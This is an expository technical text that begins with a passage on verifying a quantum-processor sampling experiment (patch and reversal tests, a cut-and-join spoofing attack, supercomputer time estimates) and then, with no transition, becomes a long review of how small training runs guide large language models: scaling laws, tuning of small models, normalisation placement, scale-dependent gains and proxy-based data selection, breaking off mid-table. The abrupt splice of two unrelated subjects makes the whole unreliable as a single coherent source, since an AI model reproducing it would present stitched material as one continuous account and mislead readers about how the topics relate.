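The patch and reversal tests agreed at every depth from 20 to 40 cycles. At 36 cycles the fitted fidelity was 0.23%, and the measured values were between 0.18% and 0.22%. Sedrakyan and colleagues ran both tests on the same qubits and at the same depth as the main experiment, so unlike Google in 2019, they did not have to extrapolate in size or depth. They still had to extrapolate from circuits with missing gates to the full circuit. Over 36 cycles, a three-patch circuit has about 117 fewer two-qubit gates than the full one. At the typical error rate of 0.19% per gate, these should make the fidelity of the full circuit about a fifth lower than the tests indicate. The reversal circuit leaves out just as many gates, so this difference does not show up as a disagreement between the tests.

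The researchers also tried the cut-and-join attack on circuits of the same kind. The best version they measured scored about 0.02%, a tenth of the processor's score. On an earlier and noisier IBM processor, the attack had matched the experimental score, and they could dismiss it only because it would have taken a lot of computation to run. The processor now outscores the attack because the hardware improved, while a spoofer's score depends on the ideal circuit and does not rise when the processor gets better.

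Sedrakyan and colleagues estimate that Frontier, a leading classical supercomputer, would need about 110 years to imitate the million samples that the processor produced in 19 seconds. They describe this as the time for one algorithm rather than a lower limit, and expect better methods to reduce it. They also show that such estimates can easily be too high. For known circuits, searching by computer for a good order of calculation for only a few minutes gave estimates of the required computation 100 to 100,000 times higher than searching for several hours.

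Checking the 61-qubit result directly would take far more computation than imitating it, because an imitation only has to match the processor's low fidelity, while a check requires computing every ideal probability exactly. Frontier would need about two days to compute one amplitude with the same method, and about 5,000 years to compute a million.

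## Small training runs as a guide to large ones

Training a large language model is too expensive to repeat for every design idea. Developers instead train each candidate design at several small sizes, fit a curve to the losses, and extend the curve to the size they plan to build. The curve is the proxy, and the full-size model's loss is the target evaluation. The small runs are also expensive in total. Lourie and colleagues cite estimates that experiments, rather than the final training run, make up most of the cost of developing a model.

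### The scaling law

The usual formula is one that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised in 2022:

L(p, d) = E + A/p^a + B/d^b

L is the loss of a well-tuned model with p parameters after training on d tokens. The other five letters are constants, which researchers estimate from the small runs. The term A/p^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size. It shrinks towards zero as p grows, at a rate set by the exponent a. B/d^b is the extra loss from limited data. E is the *irreducible loss*, which remains however large the model and its data become. It is above zero because even a perfect reader could not fully predict text.

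Suppose, with invented numbers, that E is 1.7, both exponents are 1/3, and a model has 0.4 of extra loss from its size and 0.4 from its data, for a total loss of 2.5. Multiplying the parameters by 8 halves the size term and brings the loss to 2.3. Without more data, adding parameters could never bring the loss below 2.1.

Training takes about 6pd arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on less text. At the best split, moving a little compute from parameters to data would help as much as it hurt, so a·A/p^a = b·B/d^b. As the compute c grows, the best p grows as c^(b/(a+b)), the best d grows as c^(a/(a+b)), and the reducible loss L − E falls as c^(−ab/(a+b)). In the example, a developer with 64 times the compute should multiply both parameters and data by 8, which gives a loss of 2.1. Using all the extra compute for parameters would give 2.2.

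### Two studies with opposite advice

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted curves to results from small models and concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data. Developers who followed this advice built models that were too large for the amount of text they trained on. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

Lourie and colleagues recount that later researchers traced the disagreement to three choices of method that matter most in small models. The first was whether to count the parameters in the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. The table's size depends on the vocabulary and the width of the model but not on its depth, so it makes up a large share of a tiny model. In the smallest model that Lourie and colleagues trained, adding the table to their usual count would nearly double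 the number of parameters, from 3.5 to 6.7 million. In their largest, it would add about 19%. The choice of count therefore changes the slope of a curve plotted against the number of parameters. The second choice was the length of the warm-up, the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate rises. A warm-up of fixed length takes up a larger share of a short run. The third was whether to tune the hyperparameters separately at each size.

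Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, calculated how much extra compute the earlier recipe would require, assuming the later law is correct. In their calculation, the two recipes are about equally efficient within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the earlier recipe needs 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same loss. A developer could therefore have compared the recipes at small sizes and seen little reason to prefer either. The calculation is a weaker guide to what happened historically, because it is unclear which recipe many developers used.

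### Tuning very small models

After this episode, many researchers decided that scaling laws from models with fewer than about 100 million parameters were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues argue that the small models were merely badly tuned. They trained transformers, the standard design for language models, at seven sizes from 4 to 268 million parameters, doubling each time. Every model saw 32 tokens of educational web text per parameter, about 1.5 times the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. At each size they tried random combinations of seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, the batch size and the length of the warm-up. They tried more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at 67 and 134 million parameters, and 64 at 268 million. This takes less compute than it sounds, since a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one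 graphics processor.

The law they fitted to the four smallest sizes was accurate with 256 combinations per size. With 16, the points were too scattered to fit, and with 4, no trend was visible. When they used the whole search, their forecasts of loss at 268 million parameters were typically off by about 0.0045 bits per character, a measure that does not depend on how a model divides text into tokens. These forecasts extrapolated by a factor of 8 in parameters and 64 in compute.

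Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries have a 28% chance of including one that good at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. Reaching 73% at the smaller size takes 16 tries. When a researcher is lucky at one size and unlucky at the next, the points no longer fall on a curve. Even 64 tries gave a poor extrapolation, partly because 0.1 bits is a loose standard, more than twenty times the error of the final forecasts.

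Other refinements improved a law that was already visible. Choosing the best combination separately for each amount of training data, rather than once per model size, halved the squared error on the test size. Lowering the learning rate towards zero at the end of training cut the error by 98%. Despite the size of this second effect, the main conclusion of Lourie and colleagues is that tuning matters most. They mean that the law is still recognisable without the lowered learning rate, but not without enough tuning.

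Lourie and colleagues also tried six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable law from each. This is compatible with the explanation of the dispute between Kaplan and Hoffmann, which was over how to divide compute between parameters and data. Lourie and colleagues tested whether the curve forecasts the loss, and two curves that forecast it about equally well can still imply different divisions of compute.

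### Why the floor is hard to estimate

Small models are far above the irreducible loss, so their results say little about where it lies. A high floor with a steep approach looks much like a low floor with a gentle one. Take two invented curves, where s is model size in units of 4 million parameters:

- 0.9 + 0.5/s^0.3
- 0.7 + 0.7/s^0.194

The two curves never differ by more than about 0.006 between 4 and 32 million parameters, and imperfect tuning could easily hide a difference that small. At 4 billion parameters, the first gives 0.96 and the second 0.88. This gap of 0.08 keeps growing with model size towards 0.2, the difference between the curves' floors.

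The same thing happened with real data when Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to independent samples of their runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, using 128 runs for each fit. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out because the estimates of E varied widely. Comparing two designs by extending their curves far enough therefore amounts to comparing two estimates of E, which are unreliable until the measured models are large enough for the curve to start flattening.

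In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected the training records of 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to predict the loss of the largest model in a family from smaller ones. The best error they typically obtained was about 4% of the loss. Part of this error is unavoidable, since retraining the same model from a different random start can change its loss by up to 3.5%. Most of the design changes they found in published experiments altered the loss by 4% to 50%, so a law with a 4% error can identify the large improvements but will often be wrong about the small ones.

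Predictions were much less accurate when extrapolated further. In one test, Choshen and colleagues borrowed the constants for model size from other work and fitted the rest to a single smaller model. For OLMo, a family of open models, they used a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1%. For the 175-billion-parameter model in Meta's OPT family, the error was 15% when they predicted from a model with 30 billion parameters, 25% from one with 13 billion and 37% from one with 8.7 billion.

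### How to divide the runs among sizes

A developer with a fixed budget for experiments has to choose between many small training runs and a few large ones. Choshen and colleagues found that a large model is more informative than a small one, but that several small models can be more informative than one large one because they average out the noise. They also recommend using the losses recorded during training as well as the final ones, after discarding those from the first 10% of each run.

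Lourie and colleagues derive a more exact answer by combining two results. The first describes how measurement errors affect the forecast. If E were known, the scaling law would be a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the forecast would be a weighted sum of the measurements. For four sizes evenly spaced on that scale and a forecast one step beyond the largest, the weights are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An error at the largest size therefore shifts the forecast by the same amount, while an error at the second-smallest has no effect. The weights grow as the forecast extends further beyond the measured sizes. If the four sizes run from 4 to 34 million parameters, the weight on the largest is 1.6 for a forecast at 268 million parameters and 4.3 for one at 137 billion.

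The other result is about how quickly tuning improves the loss. A model may have seven hyperparameters while only one or two combinations of them affect the loss much near the optimum. Lourie and colleagues call this smaller number the *effective number of hyperparameters*, written γ. In their experiments it fell towards one as the models grew. Leaving aside random noise, the expected gap between the best of M random tries and the true optimum shrinks as M^(−2/γ). Getting as close to the optimum as 100 tries do when γ is 2 takes about 14 tries when γ is 1 and nearly 900 when γ is 3.

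Minimising the total error for a fixed amount of compute then gives the number of runs at each size j:

M_j ∝ (|h_j| / (γ_j N_j))^(γ_j/(γ_j + 2))

Here h_j is the weight of size j in the forecast and N_j is the compute needed for one run. In the example, each size needs four times as much compute per run as the one before. The smallest size gets the most runs because they need almost no compute. The largest gets about a fifth fewer runs than the next largest but more than three times the compute. The second-smallest size has a weight of zero but still gets one run.

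Lourie and colleagues have not yet tested this plan in an experiment, and it depends on treating E as known. If E must also be estimated, the curve has one more unknown, and runs at the middle sizes are needed to show how it bends. A single run at the second size would almost certainly be badly tuned, so it would measure the bend poorly.

### Where to put the normalisation layers

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on the question of where to put the normalisation layers in a transformer, which took the field nearly three years to settle. A transformer is a stack of blocks, and each block computes an update and adds it to its input. Normalisation layers rescale the numbers passing through the network to keep them within a steady range. The original transformer of 2017 normalised the result after each addition (*post-norm*). In 2018 other researchers moved the normalisation to the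 input of each block (*pre-norm*), which made training more stable. An influential study in 2019 favoured pre-norm in most settings but post-norm for translation with plenty of data. A theoretical analysis in 2020 convinced most people that pre-norm was better.

The experiment used three sizes, with random variation in the shape of the network as well as in the training settings.

| Parameters | Post-norm runs | Pre-norm runs | Runs that cost as much as one 1-billion-parameter run |
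|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 511 | 128 | 65,536 |
| 34 million | 512 | 128 | 1,024 |
| 134 million | 128 | 128 | 64 |

The whole comparison used about as much compute as 4.6 training runs of a model with 1 billion parameters. The 256 runs at the largest size used the equivalent of 4 of those runs, and the 639 runs at the smallest size used about a hundredth of one.

Before comparing the losses, the researchers checked that the proxy worked as expected. Near the optimum, the losses from a random search should follow a particular statistical distribution. The pre-norm results fitted it readily, but only the very best few per cent of post-norm runs did. As the models grew, pre-norm runs gathered near the best loss, while many post-norm runs stayed near a worse one. Both results suggested that post-norm is harder to tune, which matches its reputation. The researchers then fitted each law to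 the two smaller sizes and predicted the third. The pre-norm forecast was excellent and the post-norm forecast only reasonable. Finally, they checked that the two designs scored similarly on simple tests of ability when their losses were equal, so that it was fair to compare losses.

Pre-norm had lower loss than post-norm over the range of sizes tested. Beyond that range, post-norm overtakes it if each design has its own irreducible loss, E, but pre-norm's advantage grows with compute if both share the same E.

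Three sizes are too few to decide between these assumptions. The part of the formula that depends on model size has three unknowns (E, A and a), and each design had three sizes, so fitting each design separately leaves no extra size for testing the estimate of E. A shared floor is reasonable in that if E reflects how unpredictable the text is, it should depend on the text and not on the network. But a real network may never reach that limit, and the fitted value of E also includes any error in the shape of the formula. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm, in agreement with the rest of the field, but they knew the accepted answer when they started.

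### Improvements whose size depends on scale

Researchers often describe an improvement by its *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. If the old method needs 3 × 10^20 operations to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 10^20, the gain is 3. When the gain is the same at every scale, one small experiment is enough to measure it. But some gains are *scale-dependent*, so they grow or shrink as compute increases.

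Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Its gain over an ordinary model is 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25, so a small test could easily miss a valuable method. Gundlach and colleagues found that a transformer's reducible loss fell roughly as compute to the power −0.093. At that rate, a gain of 1.1 lowers the reducible loss by less than 1%, well within the variation that Choshen and colleagues report between random restarts. A gain of 4 lowers it by about 12%.

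Estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts models vary widely. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites one estimate of a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and another of a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In both, the gain grows with compute, but at different rates. Forethought also gives an example of the opposite trend, a study in which filtering the training data helped at small scale but the benefit shrank with compute until it was better not to filter.

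Gundlach and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, comparing the transformer with the LSTM, the leading language-model design before it. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. The transformer's gain in compute efficiency was 7.9-fold at a high loss, which a small amount of compute can reach, and 29-fold at a lower loss. Extrapolating the curves to the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77-fold.

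Most other changes had about the same effect at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by undoing four later changes: the activation function, the normalisation, the way the model represents word order, and the learning-rate schedule. Its loss fell with compute at almost the same rate as the modern version's. Testing these four changes together on small models would therefore have given about the right answer for larger ones, at least within the range tested. Gundlach and colleagues infer that the effect of each individual change is also independent of scale. That is likely but does not strictly follow, because a benefit that grows with scale could offset one that shrinks. Normalisation is the most likely exception, given what Lourie and colleagues found about its placement.

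In the same study, the gains from individual changes did not multiply. The separately measured gains of all the changes between the LSTM and the modern transformer multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was a factor of 7.9. A team that tests ideas one at a time on small models, then adopts all the winners, should expect a smaller gain than the individual results suggest.

The extrapolated figures are much less certain than the measured ones. For the compute budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from the LSTM to an early transformer at 352. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so such figures extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude, and the dependence on scale might change over that range. The result also depends on how well the LSTMs were tuned. Gundlach and colleagues found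 little published guidance on scaling them and accept that a wider search might narrow the gap. They also subtracted the same irreducible loss, 1.9, from both designs before fitting. The same assumption of a shared floor decided the comparison of pre-norm and post-norm, and a different floor for the LSTM would change its slope.

The size of a gain also depends on the scale at which a company measures it. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 operations, so the new methods seem to give a gain of about 3. If the company instead runs the new methods at the 2025 budget, the old ones need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match them, and the gain is 2.5. Davidson uses the second number because he wants to know how fast AI could improve if compute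 stopped growing. A developer choosing a method for the next, larger model needs the gain at that larger size, which may be greater than either.

Small tests are biased against methods that improve with scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even hurt small models and help large ones. Testing at several sizes helps, because if a method's advantage over the baseline grows steadily with size, that is a reason to keep it even if it looks unimpressive in small models. These tests would still miss a method whose advantage appears only beyond the largest experiment researchers can run.

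### Correcting a small-run comparison at Meta

Some developers correct the result of a small run before acting on it. Wesanekar and colleagues did this at Meta by fitting learning curves. On the larger of their two ranking models, this reduced the error for two click-prediction tasks from about twice the noise floor to below it.

The correction accounts for reduced runs stopping early. A statistical model uses the training curves of nine earlier changes to learn how the error usually falls during training, then projects where a new run's curve would level off, with a margin of uncertainty. If the margin is too wide, the engineers discard the forecast and train at full scale. The reduced runs used 79% less compute than full ones.

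The engineers use past changes whose full-scale effects they already know to address the distortion from using a smaller network, since projecting a curve forward in time does not directly correct it. They try different ways of shrinking the model and count how often each makes a helpful change look harmful or a harmful change look helpful. They recommend rejecting any method that makes these errors in more than 15 to 20% of cases.

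The choice of which dimensions to shrink also matters. On a still larger model, Wesanekar and colleagues compared halving only the dimensions tied to its lookup tables with halving every dimension. Halving every dimension left the reduced model's accuracy 38% closer to the full model's, even though it needed 43% less computation per example. They think shrinking one part alone upsets the balance between parts that normally work together.

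## Choosing training data with small models

Developers also use small models to choose training data for large ones. Datasets built from the same web crawl can differ greatly, depending on how strictly developers remove duplicates, which pages their quality filter keeps, and how much code or scientific writing they add. A data team trains a small model on each candidate dataset, ranks the datasets by how well the small models perform, and gives the best one to the team that trains the large model. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as routine at the companies that build the most capable models. The data team normally uses the same hyperparameters for every dataset to keep the comparison fair.

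Sometimes developers need to choose the proportions in which to mix data, rather than choose between finished datasets. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe in *Olmix* how they mixed the data for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They train 30-million-parameter models, each on a different mixture, and fit a formula that predicts performance from the proportions. Their rule calls for 75 such models when there are 24 topics to mix. They then use the formula to find the mixture with the best predicted performance, which is usually one they have never tried even on a small model.

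To find out how small the models could be, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of small and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures. The rank correlation between the small and large models was about 0.89 or higher when the small models had at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 when they had 1 million, the size an earlier method had recommended. The Olmo 3 models have 7 and 32 times as many parameters as the largest models in this check.

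### Twenty-five datasets at 1 billion parameters

Measuring how often the small-model winner is the right choice is hard because it requires training large models on the losing datasets too. *DataDecide* did this for 25 datasets. It trained models of 14 sizes on each, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points per size. The resulting 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest models were trained on about 100 billion tokens.

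The target evaluation was accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1 billion parameters, averaged over the three runs. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs to compare, and guessing would give a decision accuracy of 50%.

Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset in about 80% of pairs. One of these runs takes about 2% of the compute of a run at 1 billion parameters, so a developer could rank all 25 datasets with about half the compute of one full-size run. Each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points to decision accuracy. Stopping a larger model early gave predictions as accurate as training a smaller one to the end with the same compute.

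Some of the wrong decisions were probably unavoidable. For some datasets, accuracy across repeated runs at 1 billion parameters had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most benchmarks, so two datasets whose accuracies differ by less than that are practically tied.

The average also hides large differences between benchmarks. Small models predicted the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with 100,000 times less compute than the target runs. MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, also took little compute to predict. HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, needed much more. Predictions were poor at every model size on SocialIQA, which is about everyday social situations. They were worst on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where decisions were little better than guessing until the researchers used partly trained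 versions of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves.

Some benchmarks are easier to predict than others, largely because their scores vary less between repeated runs or differ more between datasets. MMLU scores vary little between runs, and ARC Easy scores differ widely between datasets.

A finer score can improve both properties. A small model may get nearly every programming problem wrong whatever its training data, but it can still give the correct solution a higher probability after training on one dataset than on another. Scoring small models by this probability raised decision accuracy on two programming benchmarks from near chance to about 80%. With this score, MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag were also more than 80% predictable using 0.01% of the target compute, roughly enough to train a model with 10 million parameters. The advantage disappeared for larger proxies, and ordinary accuracy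 tended to become the better guide once they used more than a tenth of the target compute.

The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks. Predictions there exceeded 80% only when the researchers also scored the large models by probability instead of accuracy. That replaces the target evaluation with an easier one, and a developer who wants a model that solves more problems would still need to know whether models that score better by probability also solve more.

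The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from several model sizes and extrapolating. For the same compute, none led to better choices than ranking the datasets at one size. This is a little surprising, since only a curve can predict that one dataset will overtake another. The 80% success rate suggests that overtaking is fairly uncommon, but the measured trends crossed often, and real crossings were hard to distinguish from noise.

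### Two learning rates, two winners

*DataDecide* set the learning rate and batch size by a formula based on model size, so all 25 datasets had the same settings at each size. Wang and colleagues object that when companies train large models, the training team tunes the hyperparameters for the dataset it is given. The data team should therefore look for the dataset that gives the best model after tuning, which may not be the one that does best at settings chosen in advance.

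The better dataset can change from one reasonable training setting to another. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a widely used public dataset, and on a version from which they had removed more documents with repeated phrases, using two similar learning rates that are both common in practice. The original DCLM gave a lower loss and better average accuracy on five benchmarks at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at the slightly higher rate. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original suits lower rates better because fewer duplicates were removed from it.

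So a data team could reach either conclusion about duplicates, depending on a setting it probably copied from earlier work. Repeating the runs with that setting would only make the team more confident in whichever answer it got.

Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. This takes less compute than the obvious remedy of tuning the small model separately on each dataset, which requires many runs per candidate. Models trained at the lower rate learn slowly and would be useless as products, but they are only needed to rank the datasets.

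### Testing the very small learning rate

Wang and colleagues tested this on 23 datasets, which form 253 pairs. Ten were different mixtures of the Pile, a collection of text from many sources. Six mixed higher- and lower-quality web text in different proportions, four were versions of DCLM with stricter removal of repetition, and three were well-known public datasets. The target models had 774 million and 1 billion parameters. For each dataset, they searched a grid of six learning rates, four batch sizes and three values of weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters from growing too large. They completed more than 20,000 training runs in total, including the small ones.

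At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small models and the tuned 774-million-parameter model was below 0.75. At rates below 10^-4, it rose above 0.92 for all three families of small models tested. The correlation between a 125-million-parameter model and the tuned 1-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.95 at these low rates, whereas the usual rate of 3 × 10^-4 had produced many large errors in the ranking.

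Wang and colleagues give the small rate behind this last result as 10^-5 in their introduction but as 10^-6 in the caption of the chart that shows the same comparison. Both values are within the range they recommend for language models, so the practical advice is the same, but anyone repeating the experiment should try both.

They report Spearman's rank correlation, which does not convert exactly into decision accuracy. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.95 means that about 90% of pairs are ranked correctly, and 0.75 means about 78%. With standard rates, the ranking could be wrong enough that a team trying only the small models' top few choices at full size would end up with a loss more than 0.25 above the best available.

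When the learning rate was low, the rankings also held up under changes to the small models' batch size or weight decay, with the correlation staying above 0.90. Random variation between runs was smaller too. In one test at a very low learning rate, the correlation was already above 0.95 after about 27% of the training steps, so the method may also save compute.

### What happens in one training step

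Wang and colleagues explain the reversals by looking at a single step of training. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest, so each step moves the parameters the opposite way, by an amount proportional to the learning rate η. The resulting change in validation loss, the loss on a separate set of text, is approximately

change ≈ −η·a + (η²/2)·b

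Here a is the *alignment* between the gradient on the training data and the gradient on the validation text. It is large when a step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other. The second term depends on the *curvature* b, which measures how quickly the slope of the validation loss changes along the step. If the curvature is high, a long step may overshoot.

Halving the learning rate η halves the alignment term but divides the curvature term by four, so only alignment matters at a very small learning rate. At ordinary learning rates, curvature can reverse the order, as in this invented example.

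| Dataset | Alignment a | Curvature b | Change at η = 0.01 | Change at η = 0.1 | Change at the best η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 8 | −0.0096 | −0.060 | −0.063 |
| B | 0.9 | 4 | −0.0088 | −0.070 | −0.101 |

Dataset A reduces the loss more than B at the small learning rate but less at the larger one, with the order changing at η = 0.05.

The last column shows a limit of this explanation. B is clearly better if the developer tunes the learning rate for each dataset, yet the small rate favours A. The formula therefore explains why rankings depend on the learning rate, but not why a very small rate should identify the dataset that is best after tuning. A real training run has thousands of steps, and the evidence that small rates work over a whole run has to come from experiments.

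Wang and colleagues checked whether alignment carries over between model sizes by adding up the alignment term over the first 2,000 steps for each dataset. At small learning rates, the totals for models with 125 million and 774 million parameters had a correlation above 0.98. The small model's alignment also predicted the ranking of the tuned large models fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.88, even at higher learning rates where the correlation based on its actual loss fell below 0.4.

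Similar datasets are the hardest case because they need a smaller learning rate. In the analysis, the upper limit on the rate is proportional to the smallest difference in alignment between any two candidates. The rate cannot shrink indefinitely, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds away updates smaller than about 10^-7 to a parameter near 1.

### What the proof covers

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about *random-feature models*, which are two-layer networks whose first layer has fixed random weights, so only the last layer learns. They assume that the last layer learns by plain gradient descent on squared error and sees each example once. They also assume that the labels contain no noise and that an infinitely wide version of the network could fit each dataset exactly.

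Suppose these and a few more technical conditions hold, and two datasets have different best achievable validation losses at infinite width. Then a wide enough network trained for long enough at a small learning rate will, on average, rank the datasets in the order of those losses. Large, well-tuned networks of this kind approach those losses, so the small learning rate gives the right ranking for them too.

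The theorem does not cover transformers, in which all layers learn. It also does not cover the loss language models use or AdamW, the more elaborate training method in the experiments. It gives no practical figure for how wide the network must be.

The proof also requires the last layer to come close to fitting the data, so it sets a lower limit on the learning rate, inversely proportional to the number of steps. Above that limit, a small rate helps by reducing the noise from random batches. But Wang and colleagues say that rates of 10^-5 to 10^-6 converge too slowly for complete training, so their small language models were probably far from fitting the data. The theorem makes the method more plausible, but the case for using it on language models depends almost entirely on the experiments.

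### Fixed or tuned settings

The two studies seem to disagree about whether ordinary small runs are reliable, but they checked them against different target evaluations.

| | *DataDecide* | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 25 | 23 |
| Pairs | 300 | 253 |
| Largest target model | about 1 billion parameters | about 1 billion parameters |
| Settings of the target model | same for every dataset | tuned for each dataset |
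| Main score | accuracy on ten benchmarks | loss on the Pile |
| Agreement with small models | about 80% of pairs, at 150 million parameters | rank correlation above 0.95, at 125 million parameters and a very small learning rate |

A proxy can be valid for one of these targets and invalid for the other. Wang and colleagues give an example with 1-billion-parameter models trained on the six mixtures of higher- and lower-quality web text. At a learning rate of 0.003, the mixture with 70% higher-quality text looked best. After tuning, the mixture with 50% was best, with a loss more than 0.05 below that of the 70% mixture. A proxy that picks the 50% mixture is therefore wrong for a team committed to a rate of 0.003, even though it is right for one that will tune its model. Both rankings come from models of the same size, so scale doesn't explain the disagreement.

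The choice of score matters too. The winning dataset had the lowest loss on the Pile even though the filter had rated half its text as lower quality. The filter rated text by its resemblance to Wikipedia, which is only a small part of the Pile.

Tuning for each dataset is closer to what companies say they do, but nobody can afford to train the largest models 72 times per dataset, as ideal tuning would require. Developers tune at smaller sizes and extrapolate, as the previous section described, so their real target is probably somewhere between the two in the table. A team that reuses the same settings from one model to the next is closer to *DataDecide*.

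*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced DCLM, reports experiments suggesting that the benefit of better data is largely independent of the hyperparameters. This conflicts less with the reversal than it appears to, because a dataset with a large advantage can keep it across a range of settings, while two versions of the same dataset may differ so little that a small change in the learning rate determines which performs better. Data teams often face the second kind of comparison once they have made the big improvements.

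### Tests at other sizes

Tuning cannot fix a ranking that really depends on model size. This can happen when good text is scarce and developers have to repeat it, a case Wang and colleagues left out by showing each model its data only once. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that models with 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions of a Wikipedia-based dataset than with 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss, by 0.139. Measuring the small model more precisely would not have revealed this reversal, because runs at a single size cannot show how much each option improves as the model grows.

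A dataset's style can have a similar effect. In *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), the ranking of ordinary web datasets was mostly stable across models from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters. But MixtureVitae, which contains a lot of text resembling instructions and worked reasoning, rose from near the bottom to the middle. A team that used only the smallest models would probably have discarded it.

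Larger tests exist, but they compare fewer datasets. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of filtering data at 7 billion parameters. The correlation between these results and those of smaller models was 0.838 at 400 million parameters, 0.956 at 1 billion and 0.982 at 3 billion. This is encouraging, but a few very good or very bad datasets can raise an ordinary correlation of scores like this one. The settings were also fixed at each size.

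*FLUX* (2026) compares its own dataset, also called FLUX, with two others at 530 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. It reports the same overall order at all three sizes, with FLUX first. That agreement covers only three pairs of datasets, and the order on single benchmarks was less stable. On ARC Easy, for example, FLUX beat DCLM at 530 million parameters but lost to it at 1 billion.

Other recent work makes the proxies more accurate or reduces the compute they need, without changing the target. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, score small models on solutions written by experts. They match the ranking quality of direct evaluation with about 10,000 times less compute, but they too check against the 1-billion-parameter models from *DataDecide*. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025)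 includes targets of 13 and 32 billion parameters, but its ranking of 25 datasets goes only up to 1.2 billion.

Some comparisons may need a large model from the start. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares datasets by training models with 7 billion parameters because that was the smallest size in its setup at which most of the models beat random guessing on MMLU. *DataDecide* could use MMLU with much smaller models partly because it scored the probability of each answer's text.

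The 2026 test with the largest target model, *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, concerns fine-tuning rather than pretraining. It ranks seven selections of training data with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and again with a 7-billion-parameter one. The two rankings put 17 of the 21 pairs (81%) in the same order. The top two selections swapped places, which hardly matters because their scores at the larger size were 51.92 and 51.90. The third-ranked selection fell to fifth, 2.7 points behind the best. The study treats the small model as a way to find promising selections and recommends testing them on a larger model before drawing final conclusions.

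## Predicting what a model can do from its training loss

A developer can use a scaling law to forecast how well a planned model will predict text, but not how many exam questions it will answer correctly or whether its programs will run. Some early forecasts of task scores were based directly on a model's size or compute. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) counts OpenAI's 2023 forecast of GPT-4's coding results among them, and notes that scores often had a noisy relation to size and compute. Many researchers now predict the loss first and then convert it into a score.

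### The two-step forecast

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, forecast scores on multiple-choice tests in this way. Instead of the loss on general text, they use a *task loss*, which measures how poorly a model predicts the text of the correct answer after reading the question. In the first step, a scaling law of the usual form gives the task loss from the number of parameters and training tokens. In the second, an S-shaped curve converts the task loss into accuracy:

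accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L0)))

Here L is the task loss. The constant b is the accuracy of a very weak model, which should be close to chance, and a + b is the accuracy of a very strong one. L0 is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k sets how steep the curve is there.

The table shows two invented curves for a test with four options per question, so b is 25% and a is 75 points. Curve 1 has k = 5 and L0 = 0.8, and curve 2 has k = 4 and L0 = 0.7.

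| Task loss | Accuracy on curve 1 | Accuracy on curve 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 26.3% | 27.0% |
| 1.4 | 28.6% | 29.3% |
| 1.2 | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| 1.0 | 45.2% | 42.4% |
| 0.8 | 62.5% | 55.1% |
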